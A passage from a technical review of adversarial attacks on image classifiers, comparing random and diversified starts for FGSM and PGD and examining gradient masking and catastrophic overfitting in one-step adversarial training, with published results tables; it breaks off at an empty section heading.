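Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, argue that uniform random starts waste restarts, because points that differ greatly as images can give nearly the same class scores. Their alternative chooses starts for the variety of their outputs:

1. Choose a uniform random point in the neighbourhood.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. Together these form a vector $w$.
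3. Compute the input gradient of $w \cdot z$, the weighted sum of the logits, and keep only the signs.
4. Move every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign, and project back into the neighbourhood.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once with the same weights.
6. Run PGD from the resulting point, and draw new weights for the next restart.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x (w \cdot z(x^k)))\big).$$

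This is an FGSM step on a random weighted sum of the logits instead of the loss, so it doesn't need the correct label. If one class has a weight of 0.9 and another has −0.8, the step tends to raise the first logit and lower the second. Two steps of size $\varepsilon$ can cross the whole neighbourhood, so if the logits were linear, all the variation between starts would come from the weights.

Tashiro and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and generated ten starts for each of 100 images. The mean distance between the logits of two starts for the same image was 0.38 with uniform starts and 6.41 with diversified starts, about 17 times as large.

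A linear network would also show the narrow spread of uniform starts, which has been attributed to the nonlinearity of deep networks. Uniform noise changes a linear score with gradient $g$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}$, while a signed step changes it by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. If the gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image are normally distributed, the signed step changes the score about $\sqrt{3} \times 44 \approx 77$ times as much. The noise changes all ten logits independently, whereas the diversified start moves them in a single direction, so the ratio of the distances moved is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 24. The measured ratio is only 17, so cancellation between thousands of random pixel changes is enough to explain the narrow spread.

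### Did the wider spread help the attack?

Diversified starts made PGD more successful in every comparison that Tashiro and colleagues report. They ran PGD with and without diversified starts, using 20 restarts and the same number of gradient computations for both, so the diversified version took two fewer PGD steps. On adversarially trained networks, diversified starts lowered accuracy from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST, from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 attack used 400 gradient computations per image. An earlier PGD attack with carefully tuned settings had used 180,000 and reached 44.51%.

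They then attacked six other published defences for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The accuracies cover the whole test set.

| Defence | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 uniform starts | PGD, 20 diversified starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| B | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| C | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| D | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| E | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| F | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

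Twenty uniform starts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on five of the six defences. Diversified starts lowered it further on all six. Defence C lost another 17 points and dropped from third place to last, so an evaluation that relied on uniform starts would have ranked these defences wrongly.

A wider spread can help even if the average run gets no better. Suppose that uniform starts always succeed on one image and never on another, while diversified starts succeed 90% of the time on the first and 10% on the second. Both methods average a 50% success rate per run. After 20 restarts, uniform starts will have succeeded only on the first image, whereas diversified starts will almost certainly have succeeded on the first and have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once on the second. This fits the finding by Tashiro and colleagues that the first diversified restart is sometimes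 worse than a uniform one, because some random directions don't help the attack.

These tests don't isolate the spread as the cause. Tashiro and colleagues measured the distances on a network they had trained for the purpose, and the accuracies above come from other networks. On their own network, they also varied the size of the diversifying steps and their number, from 2 to 16, and mean accuracy changed by at most 0.05 points. Longer searches for varied starts therefore made almost no difference, although the paper doesn't give the spread for each setting.

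The choice of directions may matter as much as their variety. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) found that the class weights behind successful attacks did not follow the uniform distribution from which Tashiro and colleagues drew theirs. Some directions are more useful than others, so drawing all of them equally often slows the attack down. One plausible reason is that weights which lower the correct class's logit already move the input towards misclassification. The paper also argues against using the same number of iterations on every image. The 100-weight model supports this, because extra restarts help with borderline inputs but not with those that have a wide margin.

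### Finished one-step attacks

The distances of 0.38 and 6.41 are between attacks' starting points. Comparable measurements for the end points of R+FGSM or FGSM-RS are hard to find, because papers on these attacks usually report success rates over a whole test set. The closest published figure is for two-step PGD, which Tashiro and colleagues tried as another way to generate starts. The mean distance between its outputs was 0.43, slightly more than the 0.38 for uniform starts.

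If the loss were linear, the two PGD steps should have reduced the distance, because every run would move each feature in the same direction and the projection would bring some of the runs' values together at the same edge. The small increase suggests that gradient signs differed between starts, either because the network is nonlinear or because the dominant wrong class varied between runs. But the figure comes from 100 images and one network, and has no margin of error.

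The error margins in papers usually describe variation in overall accuracy, not in the outputs for individual images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give 45.60 ± 0.19% for networks trained with FGSM-RS, where the margin is the variation between five separately trained networks. Tashiro and colleagues give ± 0.02% for the CIFAR-10 accuracies above, which is the variation in test-set accuracy when they repeated the whole attack. Overall accuracy can vary little even when the results for individual images vary a great deal. If the result for each of 10,000 images depended on a coin toss, accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points.

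Measuring the spread of a one-step attack would take little compute. A researcher could run R+FGSM 100 times on each image and record how much each run narrows the gap between the correct logit and a fixed wrong one. Using this gap instead of the cross-entropy loss, for both the attack and the measurement, would exclude the curvature that the loss function adds. The researcher could then divide the standard deviation by the mean and compare the result with $\|g\|_2/\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient of the gap. If the predicted ratio is 1/44 and the measured ratio is 1/10, the network must curve within the neighbourhood.

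## When does a random start raise the success rate?

When the loss is linear, R+FGSM increases it by only half as much as FGSM on average. In 2017, however, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reported that the random step made the one-step attack more successful on all five ImageNet networks it tested. Those networks are now old, so the results are of little use for judging current defences, but they are still evidence that the gradient at an image can be a poor guide to the loss around it.

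### The ImageNet comparison

The researchers attacked 10,000 randomly chosen test images with FGSM and R+FGSM. As before, both attacks had a budget of 16/256 and targeted the least likely class, and R+FGSM used half its budget for the random step. The researchers also ran a two-step attack with the same target, which computes two gradients and has no random step.

Three of the networks were trained normally, and two were adversarially trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack. The error rates in the table include images that the network misclassified before the attack.

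| Network | Clean images | FGSM | R+FGSM | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | – | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

With 10,000 images, the standard error of each rate is at most 0.5 percentage points, so even the smallest increase, 5.6 points, is too large to be due to sampling error.

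The increases are larger among images that the networks classified correctly before the attack. Assuming that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, FGSM succeeded on about 6% of the correctly classified images for the adversarially trained Inception v3, and R+FGSM on about 55%. For the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the rates were about 2% and 22%.

The choice of attack also changed the ranking of the networks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had about half the error rate of the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 under FGSM, but a higher error rate than that network under R+FGSM. It still did better than the ordinary Inception v3 under R+FGSM.

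### A coin toss against a gradient

Comparing the two-step attack with R+FGSM shows how much the gradient at the original image helps. If each step of the two-step attack has size $\varepsilon/2$, the smallest that the paper allows, the attacks differ only in the first half of the movement, where R+FGSM moves each feature at random and the two-step attack follows the gradient. Both then compute a gradient at the new point and move by another $\varepsilon/2$. On a linear loss, the two-step attack would increase the loss by twice as much on average as R+FGSM.

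On four of the five networks, following the gradient worked better than following a random direction, by 4 to 14 percentage points. On the adversarially trained Inception v3 it worked worse, producing an error rate of 58.3%, compared with 64.8% for the random direction. The paper concludes that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

The earlier one-feature example shows how this can happen, because the slope of the loss has the wrong sign close to the original value. With a budget of 1, the two-step attack starts at 0, and its first step, half of its total movement, goes in the wrong direction to −0.5. The slope there has the right sign, so the second step moves back to 0 and the attack gains nothing, whereas R+FGSM gains 0.3 on average.

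The result doesn't hold for all networks trained on one-step attacks. The two-step attack was stronger than R+FGSM on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. It was also stronger on networks that the researchers trained partly on perturbations computed on other models, so that the network in training couldn't weaken all the attacks it trained on.

### Why ordinary networks became more vulnerable too

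The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the random step helps because it makes the attack more likely to escape gradient masking. This explains the large increases on the adversarially trained networks, but the error rates of the three ordinary networks also rose, by 6 to 10 percentage points. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* suggests that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data, even without adversarial training.

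Shortening the gradient step also does little to weaken the attack on such networks. When Kurakin and colleagues tested the one-step least-likely-class attack on an ordinary Inception v3, halving the step from 16 levels to 8 slightly raised the error rate, from 70.5% to 72.8%. The decision boundaries of ordinary networks are usually so close that an attacker with 16 levels needs only half of them. Step length starts to matter for FGSM only at much larger budgets. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* reports that accuracy under the attack fell slowly to almost zero as the budget grew from 32 to 128 levels.

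On the ordinary Inception v3, the shorter step alone would raise the error rate by about 2 percentage points, so most of the 10-point increase must come from computing the gradient at the randomly shifted point. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the error rate was 25.5% at 8 levels and 26.1% at 16, so the shorter step explains almost none of the 38-point increase. These comparisons are approximate because the figures come from separate experiments in two papers.

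There is also direct evidence that an attack could improve on the gradient at an ordinary image. For the ordinary Inception v3, the average cosine similarity between the one-step perturbation and a multi-step one was only 0.13. If both perturbations moved every feature by the full budget, they would agree on the direction for about 56% of the features, barely more than chance. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because an image can have many damaging perturbations that don't resemble one another.

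### Transformers

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*. They tested DeiT, a standard vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and their own variant, FDT, which skips patches that it rates as unimportant. None of the networks had adversarial training. The images came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the budget was 8/255.

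One of their attacks is FGSM-RS with the usual gradient step of 10/255. Without the random start, projection would cut this step to 8/255 and the attack would be identical to FGSM. The random start is therefore the only difference between the FGSM and FGSM-RS columns below. The last column shows a ten-step attack that starts at the original image. All figures are accuracies, averaged over three training runs.

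| Network | Clean images | FGSM | FGSM-RS | Ten steps, no random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, tiny | 64.4% | 18.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| DeiT, small | 80.9% | 40.7% | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| DeiT, base | 81.5% | 45.4% | 26.6% | 11.0% |
| FDT, small, target of 50% of patches | 81.9% | 49.4% | 24.9% | 17.9% |
| FDT, small, target of 20% of patches | 75.4% | 59.2% | 32.0% | 41.5% |

The random start lowered accuracy on all fourteen networks that Akkaya and colleagues tested. For the small DeiT, the attack's success rate on images it had classified correctly before the attack rose from about 50% to about 73%. The noise alone can't explain this, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than five times that of the random start, lowered this network's accuracy only to 74.8%.

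On the FDT network in the last row, one gradient from a random start did more damage than ten gradients from the original image. The adversarially trained Inception v3 showed a similar reversal, but the FDT network had never trained on attacks. A plausible cause is the FDT network's yes-or-no decision to process or skip each patch. The gradient doesn't capture how a small change in the image would alter that decision, so it may miss damaging perturbations. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

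FGSM-RS remained much weaker than the ten-step attack on the DeiT networks, so a random start closes only part of the gap between one gradient step and many. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports a similar gap between FGSM and PGD. A vision transformer with 80.0% accuracy on clean images kept 46.8% under FGSM and 5.1% under PGD. The paper's image-quality scores imply that the FGSM perturbations were about fifteen times as large as the PGD ones, so the attacks evidently had different budgets. A comparison at equal size would presumably have favoured PGD even more.

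Step sizes can also distort such comparisons. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), PGD at first appeared weaker than FGSM against classifiers for cybersecurity data, but it grew steadily stronger as the researchers increased its step size, and it overtook FGSM at steps of 0.05 or more. A randomised one-step attack is also sensitive to step size, since its result depends on how the attacker divides the budget between the random start and the gradient step.

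### When a random start lowers success

The MNIST tests in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* include cases where the random step didn't help. The researchers trained several small architectures, once on clean digits and once on FGSM examples, with a budget of 0.3. The attacks were untargeted, and the error rates again include digits that the network misclassified before the attack. These made up at most 2.6% of digits for the adversarially trained networks with published clean error rates.

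| Architecture | Ordinary training: FGSM | Ordinary training: R+FGSM | Adversarial training: FGSM | Adversarial training: R+FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| B, with input dropout | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| B, without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| C | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| D | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

The random step lowered the error rate on two of the ten networks and made no difference on a third. Both decreases are small, and the one from 11.6% to 11.1% could easily be due to chance. Still, the paper's summary overstates the result in saying that R+FGSM significantly outperforms FGSM on models "trained with or without adversarial training". That is true of the ImageNet networks, but on MNIST the effect on ordinary networks ranged from a 1.6-point fall in the error rate to a 5-point rise.

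The two versions of architecture B are nearly a controlled experiment on input dropout, which blanks a random fifth of the pixels during training. After adversarial training with input dropout, the random step made almost no difference, but without input dropout it raised the error rate by 36 points. The paper's explanation is that dropout makes the training attacks more varied, so the network is less able to make them fail by distorting its gradient. If so, a random start helps the attack most where training has distorted the gradient.

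The loss of success should be much clearer on a truly linear model. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports FGSM success rates of 3.7%, 8.6% and 14.3% on a logistic regression model at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These rates evidently exclude inputs the model already misclassified, since its total error was far higher. PGD gave nearly the same results because FGSM is exact for logistic regression. At a budget of 0.2, R+FGSM would lower the score on average only as much as FGSM does at 0.1, so it should succeed on roughly 4% of the inputs instead of 8.6%. The exact figure would depend on how widely the coin tosses spread the scores.

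Small budgets bring deep networks closer to this case. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM with seven-step PGD on transformers during adversarial fine-tuning, in which a pre-trained network trains further on adversarial examples. The two attacks produced similar perturbations at small budgets, but at larger budgets the perturbations diverged and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD. When FGSM already finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD, a random start can improve little and would probably waste part of the budget.

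### The effect on transfer

The random step made transfer attacks weaker. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested perturbations computed on each of the five ImageNet networks against the other four. In all 20 combinations, the error rate was 0.5 to 9.7 percentage points lower with the random step than without it. The table gives averages calculated from the published rates.

| Network that supplied the gradients | Target network | Combinations | FGSM | R+FGSM |
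|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 6 | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 6 | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 6 | 32.7% | 25.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 2 | 30.8% | 29.6% |

A random step can help on the network that supplied the gradients and hurt on another, because the length of the gradient step matters much more for transfer. The random step has no systematic effect on the target network, so only the gradient step carries over, and R+FGSM makes it half as long. On the source network, half the length is usually enough. Kurakin and colleagues measured this difference between two copies of Inception v3. When they doubled the budget from 8 to 16 levels, the number of images that fooled the source network rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other copy rose by more than 20%.

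The shorter gradient step is enough to explain why adding a random step reduces transfer between ordinary networks. Based on Kurakin and colleagues' figures, halving the budget should cut the number of transferred examples by at least a sixth. For the two ordinary targets with published clean error rates, the random step cut the errors added by attacks from other ordinary networks by only about a ninth.

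The random step reduced transfer to other networks more when the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks. FGSM perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 raised the ordinary Inception v3's error rate by 14.4 percentage points without the random step, but by only 4.7 with it. The random step nevertheless made them far more damaging to the network they were computed on. Perhaps the gradients at random points reveal weaknesses peculiar to the adversarially trained network, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

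Other attacks show a similar trade-off between success on the source network and transfer to other networks. At a budget of 16 levels, Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 and tried them on another. The second copy misclassified 56% of those made by FGSM, 46% of those made by the basic iterative method, and 13% of those made by repeated steps towards the least likely class. The attacks ranked in the opposite order by success rate on the first copy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they attack.

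*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) finds the same advantage for FGSM in malware detection. The perturbations were computed on a neural network and tested on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. FGSM transferred better than PGD at every budget, with a best success rate of 52.9% against PGD's 45.2%. PGD's perturbations were about 21% smaller on average, which may account for part of the difference.

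A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, so comparing the two also helps check whether the random step has avoided a misleading gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, FGSM produced an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 36.3% for the best transferred attack. R+FGSM did at least as well as the best transferred attack on all five ImageNet networks. On the adversarially trained MNIST architecture C, however, R+FGSM reached only 17.1%, while FGSM perturbations transferred from architecture B reached 29.3%, so the gradients at random points were still misleading.

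## Why can training on one-step attacks give false robustness?

Random starts raised the attack's success rate most on networks trained on one-step attacks. These networks resisted plain FGSM well, so a researcher who tested them only with FGSM would have judged them robust. The first experiments with such training gave little reason to doubt it.

### The early promise

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST by minimising the average of its loss on clean digits and its loss on FGSM versions of the same digits:

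$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that training on FGSM examples, recomputed as the weights changed, cut the error on such examples at a budget of 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. With a larger network, the error on clean digits also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

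As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added. A network trained on noise that moved each pixel up or down by the full budget still had an error of 86.2% under FGSM. Another, trained on noise drawn uniformly from within the budget, had an error of 90.4%. They point out that such noise usually has almost no effect on the loss, so few of the training examples are difficult.

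The controls rule out the idea that any change of the right size would have helped. They don't show that the network could resist other attacks, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with the attack it had trained on. One of their results hinted at a problem. FGSM examples transferred from the original network caused a 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from white-box examples, which were computed with its own gradients. With 10,000 test digits, the gap is about three standard errors.

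### Reading the label from the perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with FGSM examples and got a suspiciously good result. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, the attack must have corrected the network's answer on at least 12 of every 100 images, about half of its mistakes.

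"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" attributes this false robustness to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The paper defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without that label.

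If FGSM added the same pattern of signs to every CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, at a budget of 8/255, the perturbation would add $3072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$ to the input of a hidden unit whose weights were +1 and −1 in that pattern. An unrelated pattern of signs would typically change that input by only about 1.7. Real perturbations differ from image to image, but one that matched the signs of the weights on only 55% of the features would still add about 9.6.

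The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the correct label. With that attack, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

They also compared several kinds of training perturbation at an earlier stage of training. The table gives accuracies, with FGSM as the test attack.

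| Perturbation used in training | Needs the correct label | Clean images | FGSM, 2 levels | FGSM, 8 levels | FGSM, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | No | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| FGSM | Yes | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | No | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| One step towards a random class | No | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
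| One step towards the least likely class | No | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Random noise again didn't help, and replacing the correct label with the predicted one did little. The reason is unclear, because the two versions of FGSM are identical on every image the network already classifies correctly. Kurakin and colleagues recommend training with a random or least likely target class, and testing with attacks that don't use the correct label.

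Label leaking can't explain the early MNIST result, because Kurakin and colleagues re-examined that network and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. Training on an attack that avoids leaking can also give false robustness. Their network trained on the least-likely-class attack had 73.9% accuracy under that attack at 16 levels, but only 1.5% when the attack took repeated steps, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network had 23.2% accuracy, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 25.9%.

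### Two ways to reach a low training loss

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* traces the problem to the training objective. Adversarial training is meant to minimise the worst loss in the neighbourhood, but one-step training replaces that maximum with the loss at a single point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big) \Big].$$

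A network can have a low loss on one-step adversarial examples either because no nearby perturbation is damaging or because damaging perturbations exist but its gradient doesn't lead to them. The second case is gradient masking. The paper calls this solution a degenerate minimum, and it is possible because the same weights determine both the loss and the attack.

The one-feature example used earlier to explain R+FGSM is a small case of the degenerate solution. Training a network on the FGSM example there would mean training it on an input that is easier to classify than the clean one.

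To find out which solution real networks had reached, the researchers compared a one-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 ImageNet test images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, the share was 17% without adversarial training and 8% with it. The iterative attack may have missed the worst perturbation, so the true shares could be lower.

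The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was only 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. At 0.02, the two perturbations change about 51% of the features in the same direction, which is practically the same as chance.

The average length of the gradient at the original images rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had become steeper there, in directions that were of little use to an attacker. A flat loss, which might have indicated real robustness, therefore does not explain why the one-step attack failed.

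The transfer results support the same conclusion, since one-step perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks were weaker against ordinary networks too. If training had only taught the network to withstand strong FGSM perturbations, perturbations computed on it should still have been strong against other networks. They were weaker because training had made the attack worse at finding strong perturbations.

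Masking affected some images more than others. For 500 correctly classified images, the researchers looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient and caused an error. At budgets of 10 levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the images on the adversarially trained Inception v3. They found more than 90 for most of the others, so an average over the test set would hide this difference.

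The one-step attack reached a larger share of the strongest known loss, between 13% and 18%, on the networks trained partly on perturbations from other models. This supports the researchers' diagnosis.

The existence of a degenerate solution doesn't explain how training reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a weight update can't account for how changing the weights will change the attack. Each update treats the current perturbation as fixed and doesn't directly reward the network for misdirecting the next attack.

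### Collapse during training

Gradient masking can appear suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. For about the first 22 epochs its robustness was real, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong and colleagues had earlier named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

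The network's high accuracy against FGSM extends to test images, so it has overfit to the attack and not to the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion distinguish this overfitting from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images that also occurs in PGD training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of training and saved the network every 100 batches. From one saved copy to the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. More frequent measurements showed that the collapse took about 75 batches. Judged only by its clean and FGSM accuracy, the network would have appeared to improve.

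Even a weak multi-step attack did not reveal the collapse. Measured accuracy under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. An early sign was the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. The first images to lose robustness tended to be those with the smallest margin between the correct logit and the next highest.

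One-step training doesn't always collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training did about as well as PGD training at budgets of up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. On ImageNet they saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

### Lost local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to the loss of the local linearity that FGSM depends on. The drop in gradient alignment described earlier, from 0.95 to 0.05, happened in the same epoch as the fall in PGD accuracy.

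To see how this could happen, the researchers trained a network with a single convolutional layer and only four filters, at a budget of 10/255, and it collapsed too. One filter had become a kind of Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights kept growing. When they set this filter to zero, the gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

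The filter affects the gradient by switching ReLU units on and off, because only units that are on contribute to the gradient. Suppose the filter feeds 1,000 units of equal importance, of which 10 are on for the original image. Amplified noise turns on about half of them, say 500, including 5 of the original 10. The cosine between the two gradients is then

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10 \times 500}} \approx 0.07.$$

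Networks don't start out like this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 in a randomly initialised single-layer network with enough filters and image patches, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

They also tested the explanation by adding a penalty on misaligned gradients to the training loss. With the penalty, FGSM training no longer collapsed at any CIFAR-10 budget they tried, up to 32/255. This is stronger evidence than the simultaneous drops. However, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that a network trained with the penalty at 16/255 collapsed in all three of their runs. Differences in the training schedule or the strength of the penalty might explain the different results.

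Explaining the failure by lost linearity also comes close to restating the problem. FGSM will probably fail if the gradient changes direction over a short distance, but that doesn't explain why training produces such a network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

### A shortcut like a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network later assigns a chosen class to any image containing it. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain weak triggers for the correct class, and that the network learns to use these triggers through a separate internal pathway, which then dominates the gradient. This resembles label leaking, although Kurakin and colleagues had seen leaking as a flaw in the choice of attack.

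Their main experiment trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM-RS at 16/255, and penalised the network when the perturbations for images of one class resembled that class's average perturbation. Without the penalty, the final network had 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under 50-step PGD. With it, the network had 44.2% and 21.0%. The penalty also prevented collapse in a second architecture, on CIFAR-100, and with another one-step training method.

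The result fits the trigger explanation, but the penalty acts on the gradients and could have stabilised them in other ways. The published formula applies the penalty to the sign of the gradient. The sign function has zero derivative almost everywhere, so the implementation presumably uses a smooth substitute.

Other results from the same paper suggest that any trigger is weak. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, though a pattern that reveals the class should differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues respond that triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation. But all eight collapsed networks in their main comparison were less accurate on FGSM images than on images with only the random or inherited starting perturbation. A strong trigger for the correct class should have made the FGSM images easier to classify.

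They also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from the average for their layer. These outliers resemble the overgrown filter in the four-filter network. Penalising them prevented collapse, while ordinary weight regularisation did not. An epoch of training on clean images restored stability for a while, but collapse tended to return.

### Drift and forgetting

Pan asks why training doesn't undo the collapse. With each copy of the network, Pan saved a running average of its weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack along the line. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% on any path, but on the paths to collapsed networks, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

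If the training loss is nearly flat in this direction, training does almost nothing to bring the weights back. Pan argues that the weights drift there through the randomness of training, and that averaging the weights cancels most of the drift. But this argument assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, which Pan acknowledges is false for plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements. With that method, resetting the weights to their average did not save the run. A flat loss may explain why the network doesn't recover, but not what pushes it towards collapse.

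The loss may also be less flat than it seems. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, so the target probability for the correct class was about 0.6, and even a perfect network would have a loss of about 1.5. If the measured loss includes this smoothing and is, for example, 1.9, a 7.5% change is 0.14, about a third of the loss that training could still remove.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study learned features that help to identify more than one class, such as wheels for cars and trucks. For each class, they calculated how much each feature in the last layer contributed to that class's logit on adversarial examples, then added up the positive cosine similarities between classes. In a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. After catastrophic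 overfitting in a network trained on one-step attacks, it was 2.1, an average of 0.02 per pair of classes.

Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is a mechanism of the collapse. Their evidence is only correlational, because they didn't test whether the collapse still happens when one-step training preserves those features. Networks with ordinary training, which have almost no robustness, also scored far lower than adversarially trained ones, so a low score may simply accompany a lack of robustness rather than cause it. Their supporting theorems assume that training uses the exact worst-case perturbation, so they can't explain a failure specific to one-step attacks.

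### Do the explanations conflict?

Much of this evidence is compatible. A few oversized weights could amplify noise and misalign the gradients, and the network could lose its shared features once FGSM stopped producing difficult examples. Lost linearity seems to be an early stage, since Pan saw the attack directions diverge before PGD accuracy fell. Penalties on gradients, class patterns and outlying weights can all prevent the collapse, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

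The trigger and drift explanations disagree about whether training rewards the collapse. If the network learns a shortcut, its loss on the training attack should fall as it learns it. Pan found that the loss was no lower at the collapsed end of the paths. Yet the FGSM accuracy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network doubled within an epoch, which would normally mean a much lower loss on FGSM examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's figures come from test images and a different training schedule, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Repeating Pan's measurement without label smoothing, and continuing it for several epochs after the collapse, would show whether the loss falls during the collapse or only afterwards.

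## Do random starts keep one-step adversarial training from failing?

A random start can prevent collapse at small budgets, but the kind of start matters, and the usual version fails on CIFAR-10 once the budget reaches 10/255. Early results conflicted. Wong and colleagues reported that training on R+FGSM, the attack from "Ensemble Adversarial Training", did not make networks robust to full-strength PGD, but that training on their own variant, FGSM-RS, was as effective as training on PGD.

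### Two kinds of random start

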